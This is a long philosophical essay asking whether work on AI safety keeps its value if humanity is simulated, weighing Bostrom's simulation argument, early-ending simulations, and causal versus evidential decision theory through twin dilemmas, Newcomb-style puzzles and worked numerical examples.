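# If we are simulated, does work on safe AI still count? The argument from correlated choices

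## The correlation argument and the worry it answers

The simulation hypothesis is the idea that the world people take to be real is a computer simulation run by a more advanced civilization. Philosophers long treated it as a sceptical puzzle, a possibility they couldn't rule out but had little reason to believe. In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris notes that some philosophers now give it a real probability, and cites a figure of about 20 percent that the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended in 2005.

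A probability like that is awkward for anyone whose work does most of its good in the distant future. An example is safety work, meaning effort to make the arrival of advanced AI go well. It matters mostly because of the very long future humanity might have if the arrival does go well, and a simulated humanity may have no such future. Whoever runs the simulation may care about only one century and switch it off afterwards. In a short-lived simulation, one that ends before its inhabitants could have a long future, safety work protects something that will never exist. Near-term help, meaning effort that benefits people or animals now, still does good before the simulation ends.

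People have drawn conclusions of varying strength from this. Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, quotes a 2006 article by Jenkins, who expected simulators to end their simulations around the time when simulation technology spreads and called long-range planning beyond that date "futile". The economist Robin Hanson had earlier drawn a milder conclusion in *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001). He wrote that if few simulations last through all of human history, then all else equal people should care less about humanity's future and live more for today. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, relates simulation arguments to longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists usually picture humanity as very early in the history of a civilization that will one day fill much of the universe with life. Simulation arguments cast doubt on that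 picture, using the same kind of reasoning about large numbers and small probabilities that leads people to longtermism in the first place.

The correlation argument is a reply to the worry. A simulation of the past copies the history of an original, unsimulated civilization (some authors call its world "basement reality"), and that civilization did have a long future. If a simulated person and the person she copies think alike, then her decision to take up safety work is correlated with the same decision in a world where it mattered.

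### Bostrom's simulation argument

The worry would matter little if the chance that we are simulated were tiny. The best-known reason to think it isn't comes from *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom 2001). Bostrom calls a civilization "posthuman" if it has most of the technology that physical law and its supplies of matter and energy allow. Such a civilization could run ancestor simulations, which are computer simulations of people from before it became posthuman, who believe their simulated world is real. Bostrom assumes that a computer would be conscious if it reproduced the workings of a human brain in enough detail, for instance neuron by neuron.

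Bostrom then estimates how much computation a simulation would need. A simulator can leave out the inside of the Earth, compress the distant stars, and fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looks, so most of the computation goes into simulating brains. He puts the mental history of all humankind at roughly 10^32 to 10^35 operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet, built on designs that engineers can already describe, might perform 10^42 operations per second, enough to simulate that whole history in less than a ten-millionth of a second. These figures could be wrong by several orders of magnitude without much affecting the argument, since a posthuman civilization could run an enormous number of simulations with a tiny fraction of its resources.

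The rest is arithmetic. Let *p* be the fraction of civilizations at the human level that reach the posthuman stage, *f* the fraction of those that care to run ancestor simulations, and *N* the average number that each interested civilization runs. For every unsimulated person with a life like ours there are then, on average, *pfN* simulated ones, and the simulated share of all such people is

*pfN* / (*pfN* + 1).

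If one civilization in ten survives, one survivor in a hundred is interested, and each interested one runs a million simulations, *pfN* is 1,000 and the simulated share is about 99.9 percent. (Bostrom takes the early populations of simulating and non-simulating civilizations to be about equal in size; he and Kulczycki published a patch for this step in 2011.) Because *N* could be so large, only a minute *p* or a minute *f* can keep the share from approaching 1. Hence at least one of three things holds:

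1. Almost all civilizations like ours go extinct, or stall, before the posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilizations run ancestor simulations in any number.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

A further step turns the third alternative into a claim about oneself. Simulated and unsimulated people cannot tell from the inside which they are. Self-location is the question of which of several indistinguishable people one is. Bostrom answers it with a weak principle of indifference, under which a person with no further evidence should set her probability of being simulated equal to the share of people who are simulated.

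In 2001 Bostrom suggested dividing one's belief about evenly among the three alternatives, without claiming that the third is true. Greene, in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, translates this into odds of about one to two that people now living are simulated. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) speaks of a "substantial probability" and declines to give a number. Hanson leans towards the second alternative. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that he doubts the future will be so interested in us, given how little time anyone now spends simulating typical farmers or foragers.

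Nobody has good evidence about how many simulations there really are, but Thomas argues that a person can estimate her odds of being simulated without it. She starts by supposing that she is unsimulated, and considers how many simulated people there would then be for each unsimulated one. If she thinks there would be none with probability 0.9 and 100 with probability 0.1, the expected number is 10. The case in which no simulations exist then gets a weight of 9, and the case in which they exist but she is unsimulated gets a weight of 1. The case in which they exist and she is simulated gets a weight of 100, because simulated people outnumber unsimulated people there by 100 to 1. The odds that she is simulated are therefore 100 to 10, or ten to one, even though she thinks that, if she is unsimulated, probably no one will ever run such simulations. Thomas grants that the result depends heavily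 on whom she counts as relevantly similar to herself. If the class is very broad, it is hard to say whether her other evidence matters, and if it is very narrow, the expected number of simulated people in it drops.

### Why a simulation might end early

Being simulated does not undermine the case for safety work if the simulation runs for billions of years, but there are two kinds of reasons to think that many simulations would end sooner.

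One reason to stop a simulation early is the computing power it would otherwise need. Every computation inside a simulation has to run on hardware outside it, and a mature civilization does a great deal of computing. In *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016), Brian Tomasik points out that emulating a planet-sized computer probably takes at least a planet-sized computer. The computing power needed for one simulation with a long future could instead run a great many that stop before their civilizations mature. Bostrom had already remarked that even a single simulated posthuman civilization might take too much computing power, in which case people should expect their simulation to stop when they are about to reach that stage. The problem gets worse if the simulated people start running simulations of their own. Greene compares this to a program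 caught in an endless loop, which programmers today usually terminate. Simulators could instead alter physics or human motives so that the inhabitants never build such computers, but the resulting history would be of little use to a researcher who wants to know how history might have gone.

The other is what simulators would want to look at. Hanson guesses that perhaps the vast majority of simulations would serve as entertainment, and describes one that recreates a party at the turn of the millennium for a single guest. It lasts one night and contains only the people in the building and a few who are visible from it. Greene thinks research is at least as likely a purpose. To learn what caused the First World War, a simulator would have to simulate the period before it a very large number of times, with varied starting conditions, and look for trends. Neither purpose requires simulating the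 following million years. Tomasik adds that the period just before a civilization can settle space would be especially interesting, since so much depends on how it goes, and people now living seem to be in or near that period.

This worry applies especially to safety work because of its timing. Advanced AI is among the technologies that could bring a civilization to maturity, when simulating it would take far more computation. A simulator trying to save computation would thus end the simulation close to the time when safety work should begin to produce benefits.

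None of this is certain. Tomasik considers a simulator with unlimited computing power, who might run whole universes from beginning to end and look up the parts of interest, though he still expects short runs to be more common. Bostrom suggests that simulators could keep simulated civilizations from using too much computing power, or could end a civilization without ending the individuals in it. He advises people in a simulation to do, to a first approximation, what they would do outside one. His examples are brushing one's teeth, getting enough sleep, and being kind to people and animals. These all bring benefits within a lifetime, so the advice is little help to someone deciding whether to devote a career to the next billion years.

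### The argument in steps

The correlation argument grants that a simulation may be short-lived. It runs as follows.

1. The original civilization contained people who faced the choice that people face now, between safety work and other ways of doing good. (Empirical.)
2. The choice of a simulated person and the choice of the person she copies go together: if she takes up safety work, her original very probably did so too. (Empirical.)
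3. A rational chooser should count this connection, even though her choice does not cause the original's. (A claim about rationality.)
4. The original's choice affected a vast future. (Empirical.)
5. So safety work keeps its value for a person who may be simulated.

Someone inside a simulation cannot check premise 1 or premise 4. Premise 1 depends on what simulators choose to simulate, since a wholly invented cast of characters has no originals. Premise 4 depends on how large the original's future was and how far people at this stage could shape it.

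Premise 2 comes in degrees. The correlation between two copies, *r*, is the probability that one chooses an option if the other does, minus the probability that it chooses that option if the other does not. If the original takes up safety work with probability 0.9 when the simulated person does and 0.3 when she does not, *r* is 0.6. Two people who toss separate coins have an *r* of 0, and two machines running the same program on the same input have an *r* of 1. Tomasik defines a copy as a physical structure whose high-level decision-making mirrors one's own exactly, which makes *r* equal to 1. The copy need not share one's surroundings, only one's sensory inputs and behaviour for some stretch of time, possibly a short one. Simulators who work from incomplete records may produce a much less exact copy.

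Premise 3 is a different kind of claim, and no discovery about simulators would settle it. The original may have lived and died long before the simulation began, and nothing that happens in the simulation can affect her. The question is whether a chooser should still give weight to what her choice reveals about the original's, or treat the two choices as in some sense one. Decision theorists have disagreed about this in much simpler cases.

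### An exact twin and four decision theories

One of those simpler cases is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact twin. 80,000 Hours' *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* includes a version of it, the thought experiment that most persuades Carlsmith that a person can in some sense "control" events she has no causal contact with, including past events. In it, a deterministic AI system wants money for itself and does not care about copies of itself. The system and a perfect copy of it sit in identical rooms, out of contact, and each must either send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself. Because they run the same program on the same inputs, they will do the same thing.

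Under causal decision theory (CDT), the right act is the one whose causal effects are best in expectation. Nothing done in one room affects the other. If the twin sends the million, taking the thousand brings the total to $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If the twin does not, taking it yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Taking the thousand is better by $1,000 either way, so a follower of CDT takes it. Her twin does the same, and each leaves with $1,000.

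Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the right act is the one that would be the best news, counting everything the act is evidence for. Sending the money is conclusive evidence that the twin is sending it too, and so that a million dollars is on its way. Taking the thousand is evidence that no million is coming, so a follower of EDT sends the money.

Functional decision theory (FDT) also favours sending, for a different reason. Its followers choose as if they were fixing the output of their decision procedure wherever it runs. Here it runs in both rooms, and the output "send" leaves both twins rich. FDT differs from EDT when choices match without a shared procedure behind them, for instance because two strangers have unknowingly taken the same drug and it makes them both generous. EDT can give weight to such a match, but FDT gives it none.

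Followers of updateless decision theory (UDT) choose the policy that looked best before they observed anything, where a policy is a rule for how to act on each possible observation. Before either twin sees its room, the policy "send" looks best because it would get each of them a million, so followers of UDT also send. UDT is distinctive in how it treats information about the chooser's own position. If a note on the wall told her that she was the copy, she would still follow the policy that looked best before she read it.

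In the simulation case, the original takes the place of the twin in the other room, and the long future takes the place of the million dollars. The twin's million arrives in the chooser's own account, so even a purely selfish agent has a reason to send the money. But the long future belongs to the original's descendants, whom a person in a short-lived simulation will never meet. The correlation argument therefore needs a chooser who cares about those descendants as well as the people in her own world. This is a further premise, though most people who do safety work for the sake of future generations would readily accept it.

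### One original and 999 copies

We can compare the theories with one example. The original civilization contains one person, and 999 simulated copies of her each live in a separate short-lived simulation. None of the 1,000 can tell which one she is. Each must choose between safety work and near-term help. Safety work is worth 10,000 units if the original does it and nothing if a copy does it. Near-term help is worth 1 unit per person who gives it, whether she is the original or a copy.

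| | Done by the original | Done by one simulated copy | Done by all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Near-term help | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody knows how many copies of anyone exist, and the value of safety work could be many orders of magnitude higher or lower. The 10,000 units are an expected value, which allows for the chance that one person's effort makes no difference. The zero depends on the assumption that all 999 simulations are short. The 1 in every simulation depends on the assumption that the intended recipients of near-term help exist there and can feel its benefit. That assumption fails in Hanson's party simulation, where a guest who resolves to help the poor in Ethiopia helps nobody because the simulation contains no Ethiopia.

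"Safety work keeps its value" can mean that safety work is still worth something to a person who is probably simulated, or that it still beats the alternatives. The first can be true when the second is false. If the value of safety work in the original were 500 units instead of 10,000, and all 1,000 people chose alike, safety work would produce 500 units in total and near-term help would produce 1,000. Safety work would be far from futile, but near-term help would be the better choice.

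The five steps above, if they are sound, show only that safety work is still worth something. Whether it is worth more than near-term help depends on the size of the original's future and the number of copies, and correlation increases the value of both options. If a thousand people choose near-term help together, beneficiaries in a thousand worlds receive it. Tomasik, who built a quantitative model of this comparison in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, began with the way correlation multiplies short-term good deeds.

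## The causal view: weigh safety work by the chance of being the original

A follower of causal decision theory counts only the effects of her own act and ignores what it is merely correlated with. If she is a simulated copy, her safety work has no effect on the original civilization. So she values the work at what it would be worth if she were the original, multiplied by the probability that she is.

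### The case for counting only effects

In the example, none of the 999 copies can change the original's choice. Whether or not the original did safety work and produced its 10,000 units, a copy adds 1 unit by giving near-term help and nothing by doing safety work. A copy who does safety work because her choice is correlated with the original's therefore gives up a benefit to people in her own world, and gains only evidence that the original, in another world, did safety work too.

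Most people reason this way in ordinary life. Suppose a woman takes after her late grandmother in nearly everything. She knows her grandmother once had the chance to leave her savings to a hospital, but not whether she did. If the woman gives to a hospital today, her gift is some evidence that her grandmother gave too, and therefore that more patients recovered in 1950. Hardly anyone would count those patients as a reason to give today.

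Causal accounting also adds up neatly. Each of the 1,000 people in the example has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the original, so if they all do safety work, each expects to produce 10 units. Together they expect 10,000, which is what the original in fact produces. If each of them instead took credit for the full 10,000, they would claim ten million units between them. (This isn't decisive. Someone who gives weight to correlation is comparing whole outcomes, and has no need to add up the claims of different people.)

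### How the possibility of simulation lowers the stakes

Hanson's method fits the causal view, though he never mentions decision theory. He tells readers to base their decisions on a weighted average over the worlds they might live in, so a more probable simulation should influence their choices more. By "should" he means whatever satisfies ordinary human preferences, such as living long, avoiding pain, wanting the same for others and having influence. His advice to care less about humanity's future follows from the average, because a person who may be simulated faces a higher chance that her world will end soon. He adds that the advice holds even for someone very unsure how long a typical simulation lasts.

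It would not hold if every simulation faithfully reproduced all of human history, including the indefinite future. In that case, Hanson thinks, only people who want to influence the "real" world, or be well thought of there, would have a reason to change their behaviour. Such influence would be harder to get than it seems, because they could reach the real world only through whoever was watching the simulation.

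The researcher Pablo Stafforini applied similar reasoning to human extinction, in the post that first got Tomasik thinking about the subject. He went through Bostrom's three alternatives. If almost all civilizations die out before maturity, ours will probably perish soon anyway, and preventing one particular disaster gains little. If almost all people like us are simulated, the simulators might well restart the simulation soon after its inhabitants killed themselves. Extinction is as bad as it first appeared only if mature civilizations do not run ancestor simulations. Stafforini concluded that anyone who sees a chance of ancestor simulations should find extinction "much less serious" than before. Tomasik extends the point from preventing extinction to work that tries to make the far future less bad.

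How much less serious extinction becomes depends on the probabilities. Bostrom once suggested dividing belief evenly among the three alternatives. Someone who does this and accepts everything Stafforini says about them still assigns a one-third probability to the case in which extinction is as bad as it looked. Her estimate of the stakes falls by a factor of three, which makes little difference to a number with dozens of zeros. The idea of a restart also rests on a guess about what simulators would want.

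The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considered a much larger reduction. In a remark that Tomasik quotes, he supposes that a person's experience of looking around a room happens in 10^20 ancestor simulations for every time it happens in unsimulated reality. In that case "your probable leverage on the future is diluted", though he adds that it may still be large. For example, the far future might contain 10^52 people, according to an estimate by Bostrom that Tomasik cites. If someone who was certainly the original raised the chance of that future by one in a trillion, their work would be worth 10^40 expected lives. Dividing by 10^20 to account for the simulations leaves 10^20 expected lives, still far more than anyone could help in the near term.

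This calculation treats the size of the future and the number of simulations as independent, but they may not be. Tomasik illustrates this with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for a few dollars and claims to control the fate of an astronomical number of people, *N*. A universe that can hold *N* people can also hold many people who hear the same claim from liars, pranksters or hallucinations. If the number of these false claims grows in proportion to *N*, the probability that any given mugger is genuine is about *k*/*N* for some constant *k*. The expected number of people saved by paying is then about *k*, however large *N* is.

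A larger future could also contain more simulations of people like us, since a civilization that fills a galaxy with computers can run more ancestor simulations than one that fills a single planet. If the number of simulations rises in proportion to the size of the future, a future ten times as large makes safety work ten times as valuable for the original but makes any given person ten times less likely to be the original, so the two effects cancel. A causal case for safety work therefore can't rest on the size of the future alone. It also depends on simulations of people like us taking up only a small part of that future.

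### Acting like Napoleon

The causal view has its own defence of safety work, which Tomasik credits to the futurist Michael Vassar. Suppose you believe you are Napoleon, and you know that everyone else who believes this is in a mental institution. Vassar says you should still act like Napoleon, because your actions matter a great deal if you really are him. If you are a patient, acting like Napoleon does little good or harm. For simulations, Tomasik describes the same approach as focusing on the possibility that we are in unsimulated reality, where we can still have a huge impact.

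In the example, a person expects 10,000 / 1,000 = 10 units from safety work and 1 unit from near-term help, so she should choose safety work, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

This calculation does not use the correlation *r*. She would get the same answer if the other 999 people decided by tossing coins, or if they were nothing like her and merely faced the same apparent situation. Vassar's defence therefore does not rely on the second and third steps of the correlation argument, the empirical claim that copies choose alike and the claim that a rational chooser should take this into account. It still assumes that the original has a large future that her work can affect and that the chooser has some chance of being the original, so it does not apply to someone who has learned that she is simulated.

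It also stops working when there are enough simulations. The table uses the example's values and changes only the number of people (the original plus all her copies).

| People in all | Chance of being the original | Safety work, expected units | Near-term help, expected units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
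| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 1 |

At 10,000 people the two options tie, and beyond that near-term help is better. The threshold is the value of safety work to the original divided by the value of near-term help to anyone. If safety work were worth a trillion units, near-term help would be better only beyond a trillion people. So "act like Napoleon" is good advice only while a patient loses little by it compared with what the real emperor would gain, after allowing for the number of patients.

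The threshold depends on several assumptions, including that near-term help does as much good inside a simulation as outside it. Hanson doubts this. He suggests that simulators might generate the behaviour of people far from the centre of interest at random from statistics, or replay it from records of earlier simulations, and that a crowd might consist of very simple programs. He concludes that people who may be simulated should care less about how their actions affect the rest of the world. Suppose the intended recipients of near-term help really exist in only one simulation in ten. In the example with 1,000 people, near-term help is then worth about 0.1 units on average instead of 1, and it overtakes safety work only when there are roughly 100,000 people in all.

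Another assumption is that safety work achieves nothing in a simulation, but Hanson's essay suggests a way it might. If simulators prefer worlds that resemble their own recorded history, and that history led to rich and powerful descendants, then people who want their world to continue should want it to look as though it is heading the same way. Visible progress on making AI safe might help. But Hanson also warns that a simulation might end soon after the event that made it interesting, so the simulators could lose interest just when the transition to advanced AI succeeds. There are reasons on both sides and no evidence about simulators' preferences, so zero is a reasonable estimate of the work's value in a simulation. Even a small value would matter, though, because it would apply in nearly every case. If safety work were worth 1 unit in each simulation, near-term help would never overtake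 it.

The table is also based on a known number of simulations. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that no simulations exist can expect at least 1,000 units from safety work, unless, under her rule for self-location, she should lower that chance because there would be so many simulated people if simulations did exist.

### Important times may attract more simulations

The number of simulations of a period may also depend on how important the period is. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill considers the claim that people now alive can do more for the long-run future, per unit of resources spent directly, than people at any other time. One of his three arguments against the claim is that our descendants would probably simulate the most influential period far more often than other periods, just as historians today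 study the industrial revolution more than fourth-century Indonesia. So a person who seems to be living at the most influential time has a reason to suspect that she is simulated.

MacAskill thinks the case for AI safety work is much weaker in a simulation, partly because the future there is more likely to be short. Also, if the simulators would run another simulation afterwards, prolonging this one adds nothing to the total amount of experience. So the probability that matters for action is that the present is both pivotal and unsimulated, and evidence that it is pivotal should do little to raise that probability. But he is reluctant to conclude that we are simulated, and finds it more natural to suspect that the arguments for the importance of the present are weaker than they look.

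MacAskill developed the post into a paper, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), but the argument does not appear there. He relies instead on the low prior probability of being among the most influential people ever, and on expecting later generations to know more than we do. He notes in passing that nobody has a good theory for evaluating tiny probabilities of enormous amounts of value. This is a difficulty for Vassar's defence too, because many people would accept multiplying 10,000 by one in 1,000, but fewer would base a career on a probability of one in 10^20, even if the multiplication favoured it.

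Carl Shulman replied in the comments on the 2019 post that simulations do not reduce the impact of the people who really live at a pivotal time. In his illustration, these people influence 10^60 future people and have their lives simulated 10^50 times, while people in a less pivotal period influence 10^55 and have their lives simulated 10^42 times. Even at the pivotal time, simulated lives are a tiny share of the lives at stake, so the unsimulated case still accounts for most of the expected value. Shulman allowed that this would change if most of the value in history lay inside simulations, which is the same condition as the threshold in the table, on a larger scale.

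MacAskill agreed that a person might have good reason to act as though her time were the most influential even if she thought this very unlikely, because otherwise she is probably simulated and her actions matter little anyway. Vassar reasoned the same way. But MacAskill pointed out that simulations could still change which possibility she should plan for. In Shulman's illustration, dividing influence by the number of simulations leaves 10^10 future people for the pivotal period and 10^13 for the less pivotal one. A person unsure which period she lives in would then have reason to plan as if she lived in the less pivotal one, because she would be much more likely to be unsimulated there.

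Another commenter objected that this result comes from combining causal decision theory with a particular rule for self-location. If the two possibilities were equally likely, someone choosing in advance for everybody, real and simulated, would tell them all to do what is best for the most influential time. The commenter added that a follower of evidential decision theory would reach the same conclusion even using MacAskill's probabilities, because she would act as if deciding for the real person and all the simulations at once.

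## The evidential view: a simulated choice as evidence about the original's choice

A follower of evidential decision theory agrees with a follower of CDT that she has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the original. But she also treats her own choice as evidence about what the original chose. If the two of them reason alike, the original is more likely to have taken up safety work if she takes it up herself, and she counts this in favour of doing so.

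Both theories tell a chooser to maximise expected value. MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021), in *The Evidentialist's Wager*, trace the whole disagreement to the probabilities that go into the sum. Under EDT, the value of an act *A* is

*P*(*O*₁ | *A*) × *V*(*O*₁) + … + *P*(*O*ₙ | *A*) × *V*(*O*ₙ).

Here *O*₁ to *O*ₙ are the possible outcomes, *V*(*O*) is how much the chooser values an outcome, and *P*(*O* | *A*) is the probability of that outcome given that she does *A*. CDT replaces *P*(*O* | *A*) with the probability that *O* would happen if she did *A*, holding fixed everything that *A* does not cause. The two sums differ only when an act is evidence for something it does not cause.

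*Can you control the past?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes a prisoner's dilemma between exact twins, in which each can take $1,000 or send the other $1 million. Suppose one twin starts out 99 percent sure that the other will take the $1,000. Under causal decision theory (CDT), taking the money is worth $11,000 to her (the $1,000 plus a 1 percent chance of $1 million), and sending the million is worth $10,000. But if she understood the set-up, she would expect about $1 million after sending, because the other twin does whatever she does. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Carlsmith says CDT's basic mistake is that its followers choose by expected values that they should not expect.

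### Evidence across distance and time

Carlsmith gives each twin a whiteboard. A twin who wants a sentence to appear on the other's board only has to write it on her own board. If someone offered her ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, she would fail whatever she tried.

A choice can also be evidence about an earlier system. Suppose technicians copy a deterministic AI system on Monday, keep a stored version of the original, and see the copy make a choice on Friday. The stored version would make the same choice if someone ran it on Friday's inputs. What it would do on those inputs was already settled on Monday, but Friday's choice is conclusive evidence of it even before anyone runs the stored version. Similarly, a person in an ancestor simulation doesn't know what the original chose, but their own choice is evidence of it because the original went through much the same reasoning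 earlier.

The match between the twins need not be perfect. If one wears a green hat and the other a red one, an observer who saw one of them send the money would still become much more confident that the other had sent it too, and the twin herself has no reason to ignore that inference. A light that signals to one twin that her copy has already chosen is a more serious difference. It could weaken the correlation, because some people who see such a light start to think that the other's choice is made and they might as well take the thousand, while the twin who chose first saw no light. Carlsmith thinks the argument survives to the extent that the correlation does. A simulated person's suspicion that she is simulated could have the same effect as the light if the original never had that suspicion.

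### What correlation adds to the value of safety work

In the example, the value of safety work means how much better a chooser expects things to go if she does it than if she does not, ignoring any near-term help.

With probability 1/1,000 she is the original. This possibility contributes the same 10 units (10,000 / 1,000) that a follower of CDT counts.

With probability 999/1,000 she is a simulated copy. Let *a* be the probability that the original does safety work if she does, and *b* the probability that the original does it if she does not. She expects 10,000*a* units from the original in the first case and 10,000*b* in the second. The difference is 10,000(*a* − *b*), and *a* − *b* is the correlation *r*. So this possibility contributes 999/1,000 × 10,000 × *r* = 9,990*r* units. Adding the two gives

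value of safety work = 10 + 9,990*r*.

If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.3, she expects 9,001 units if she does safety work and 2,997 if she does not. Only the difference, 6,004 units, counts in favour of the work, because she would expect the 2,997 anyway. The formula assumes that *r* is the same for every pair among the 1,000 people, and that her choice is no evidence about which of them she is.

For any number of people *N* and any value *V* of the original's safety work, the formula becomes *V*/*N* + (1 − 1/*N*)*Vr*. The table keeps *V* at 10,000.

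| Correlation *r* | Value with 1,000 people | Value with 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 110 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 1,009 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 6,004 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

On the causal view, the value of safety work falls a thousandfold if there are a thousand times as many people. With even a modest correlation, the number of people hardly matters, because what a copy learns about the original doesn't depend on how many other copies there are. In Yudkowsky's illustration, simulations reduce the value of safety work from 10^40 lives to 10^20. A correlation *r* of one in a thousand would raise it to about 10^37.

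The formula also covers a person who has learned that she is simulated, whom Vassar's "act like Napoleon" defence cannot help. For her, the evidential value of safety work is 10,000*r*, provided that learning this has not made her reason differently from the original.

### Managing the news

The oldest complaint about EDT is that its followers try to arrange good news for themselves instead of improving the world. The philosopher David Lewis called this "managing the news". Carlsmith shows the force of this complaint with a version of Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. A young woman's great-grandfather, long dead, has left her two boxes in the attic. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is closed, and he put a million dollars in it if he predicted she would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted she would take both. His predictions were right 80 percent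 of the time.

A follower of EDT expects $800,000 from taking only the closed box and $201,000 from taking both, so she takes only the closed box. A follower of CDT finds this absurd, because the money is either there or it isn't, and a friend who could see into the closed box would advise taking both whatever he saw. Likewise, a friend who knew what the original had done would tell a simulated copy to help people in her own world.

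(Some defenders of CDT suggest that a predictor might work by simulating the chooser. She might then be the simulation, and her choice would cause the predictor to fill the box. An ancestor simulation offers no such way out, because the copy chooses after the original has already acted.)

One reply is that rational people cannot manage the news at will. Someone who fears that her candidate lost yesterday's election gains nothing by writing "Candidate Wins" on the front page of the newspaper, because she knows she wrote it. Under EDT, an act counts as evidence only if it should change the beliefs of someone who knows how it came about. This condition rules out self-deception but not the attic case.

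Carlsmith's other reply is that if the world is deterministic, the future is as fixed as the past. People still deliberate about the future, and by choosing they find out which future it was always going to be. He sees no reason to limit such reasoning to what people can cause. A commenter on *Can you control the past* used the same point to object that only one of the two joint outcomes, both twins sending or both taking, is consistent with the program that has already been copied, so it is wrong to say that both are available. But the same is true of every choice in a deterministic world, so if it made this deliberation pointless, it would make all deliberation pointless. A follower of CDT can accept that and still insist that what she does affects only the future.

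As *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)* notes, the philosopher Cian Dorr has argued that in a deterministic world the past would have been different if a person had acted differently now. If he is right, a version of CDT that relies on what would have happened could agree with EDT in some cases where the two seem to conflict.

The complaint has more force in a case called XOR blackmail, which Carlsmith takes from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares and finds close to damning for EDT. An accurate predictor finds out whether a house has termites, which would cost the owner a million dollars. If either the owner would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter asking for it or the house has termites, but not both, she sends the letter. An owner who receives it and pays can infer that he has no termites, and one who refuses can infer that he has them. A follower of EDT therefore pays. But paying doesn't prevent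 termites. Suppose one house in a hundred has them, whether or not the owner would pay. Of a hundred owners who would pay, the 99 without termites get the letter and lose $1,000 each, while of a hundred who would refuse, only the one with termites gets it.

A copy and the original tend to choose alike because they reason alike, whether or not anyone sends them a letter. Willingness to pay, by contrast, is unrelated to termites among homeowners as a whole, and the letter creates a correlation only among those who receive it. A similar problem could still arise for copies if simulators chose whom to copy by how well their civilizations had fared.

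Carlsmith leans slightly towards evidential decision theory over causal decision theory, and only in theory. He asks whether someone reading about the prison camps of the First World War has a reason to be kinder today, because her kindness would be weak evidence that the guards were kind. Some people will say that the correlation is too weak. Others will say that nobody should be trying to improve what happened in 1916, so a stronger correlation wouldn't change their minds.

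### When she already knows her own motives

Another objection accepts that evidence counts, but denies that her choice provides any. It grew out of a defence of EDT. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* discusses a medical case that Yudkowsky devised. Of people who chew gum, 90 percent die of throat abscesses before age 50, compared with 10 percent of those who do not. The cause is a gene that makes people vulnerable to abscesses and also inclines them to chew. Chewing itself protects against abscesses, whether or not someone has the gene. Among carriers, 89 percent of chewers die, compared with 99 percent of non-chewers. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8 and 11 percent. Everyone should chew, but chewing is evidence of having the gene, so EDT seems to recommend against it.

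The usual answer is the tickle defence. If the gene works by causing a craving, a person who notices the craving already has evidence that she carries the gene. Chewing gives her no further evidence, so she can follow EDT and still chew. Oesterheld compares this to seeing a wet lawn, which is no evidence of rain if one already knows that the sprinkler has been on.

The defence stops EDT from making a foolish recommendation, but it could also undermine the correlation argument. Suppose that half of all people have an altruistic temperament, which a simulated person always shares with the original. People with this temperament take up safety work with probability 0.9, and others with probability 0.1. Given their shared temperament, the two decide independently. If the simulated person knows nothing about her own temperament, the probability that the original did safety work is 0.82 if she does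 it and 0.18 if she doesn't. So *r* is 0.64 and the work is worth about 6,404 units. But if she already knows that she has the temperament, the probability that the original did safety work is 0.9 whatever she does. Then *r* is 0, and the work is worth only its causal value of 10 units.

So the *r* in the formula must be the correlation that remains after she accounts for everything she knows about herself. Oesterheld's answer to the medical cases suggests a possible source for this correlation. In the gum case, a common cause acts on the decision. When two people share a way of reasoning, the same reasoning produces both decisions, and a chooser who knows her motives may still not know what she will decide. By finishing her reasoning, she learns both her own decision and what the original concluded from the same starting point. For an exact copy facing the same inputs, *r* stays at 1 however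 well she knows her motives, as long as she has not yet worked out her choice. If the two people share a temperament but reason differently from motives to decisions, *r* may be close to 0.

The tickle defence works fully only for people who know everything that influences their decisions, and few real people do. Carlsmith, drawing on the researcher Abram Demski, also notes that a version of EDT whose followers always had this knowledge might turn into CDT in practice. They would take both of the great-grandfather's boxes, and might even take the thousand in the case of the exact twin. A supporter of the correlation argument who uses the tickle defence in medical cases therefore has to explain why it doesn't also apply to copies.

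### How far correlation reaches

Oesterheld writes about cooperation with distant beings in a very large universe, which requires correlation with minds that are far from exact copies. He begins with a game devised by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each choose, without communicating, between adding $2 to every other player's winnings and adding $5 to their own. Each gets $38 if all are generous, but only $5 if all are selfish. Oesterheld thinks the generous choice is clearly right with 20 exact copies, and remains right if one player is better at basketball or has read the rules in a different font, because such differences don't affect the players' reasoning. As the players become less alike, the correlation between their choices gradually weakens.

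Independent knowledge of what others choose also weakens this evidence. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who has become almost perfect at predicting the replies and tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will be selfish. After that, her own choice gives her almost no evidence about theirs. Likewise, the more independent information a simulated person had about what the original did, the less evidence her own choice would add.

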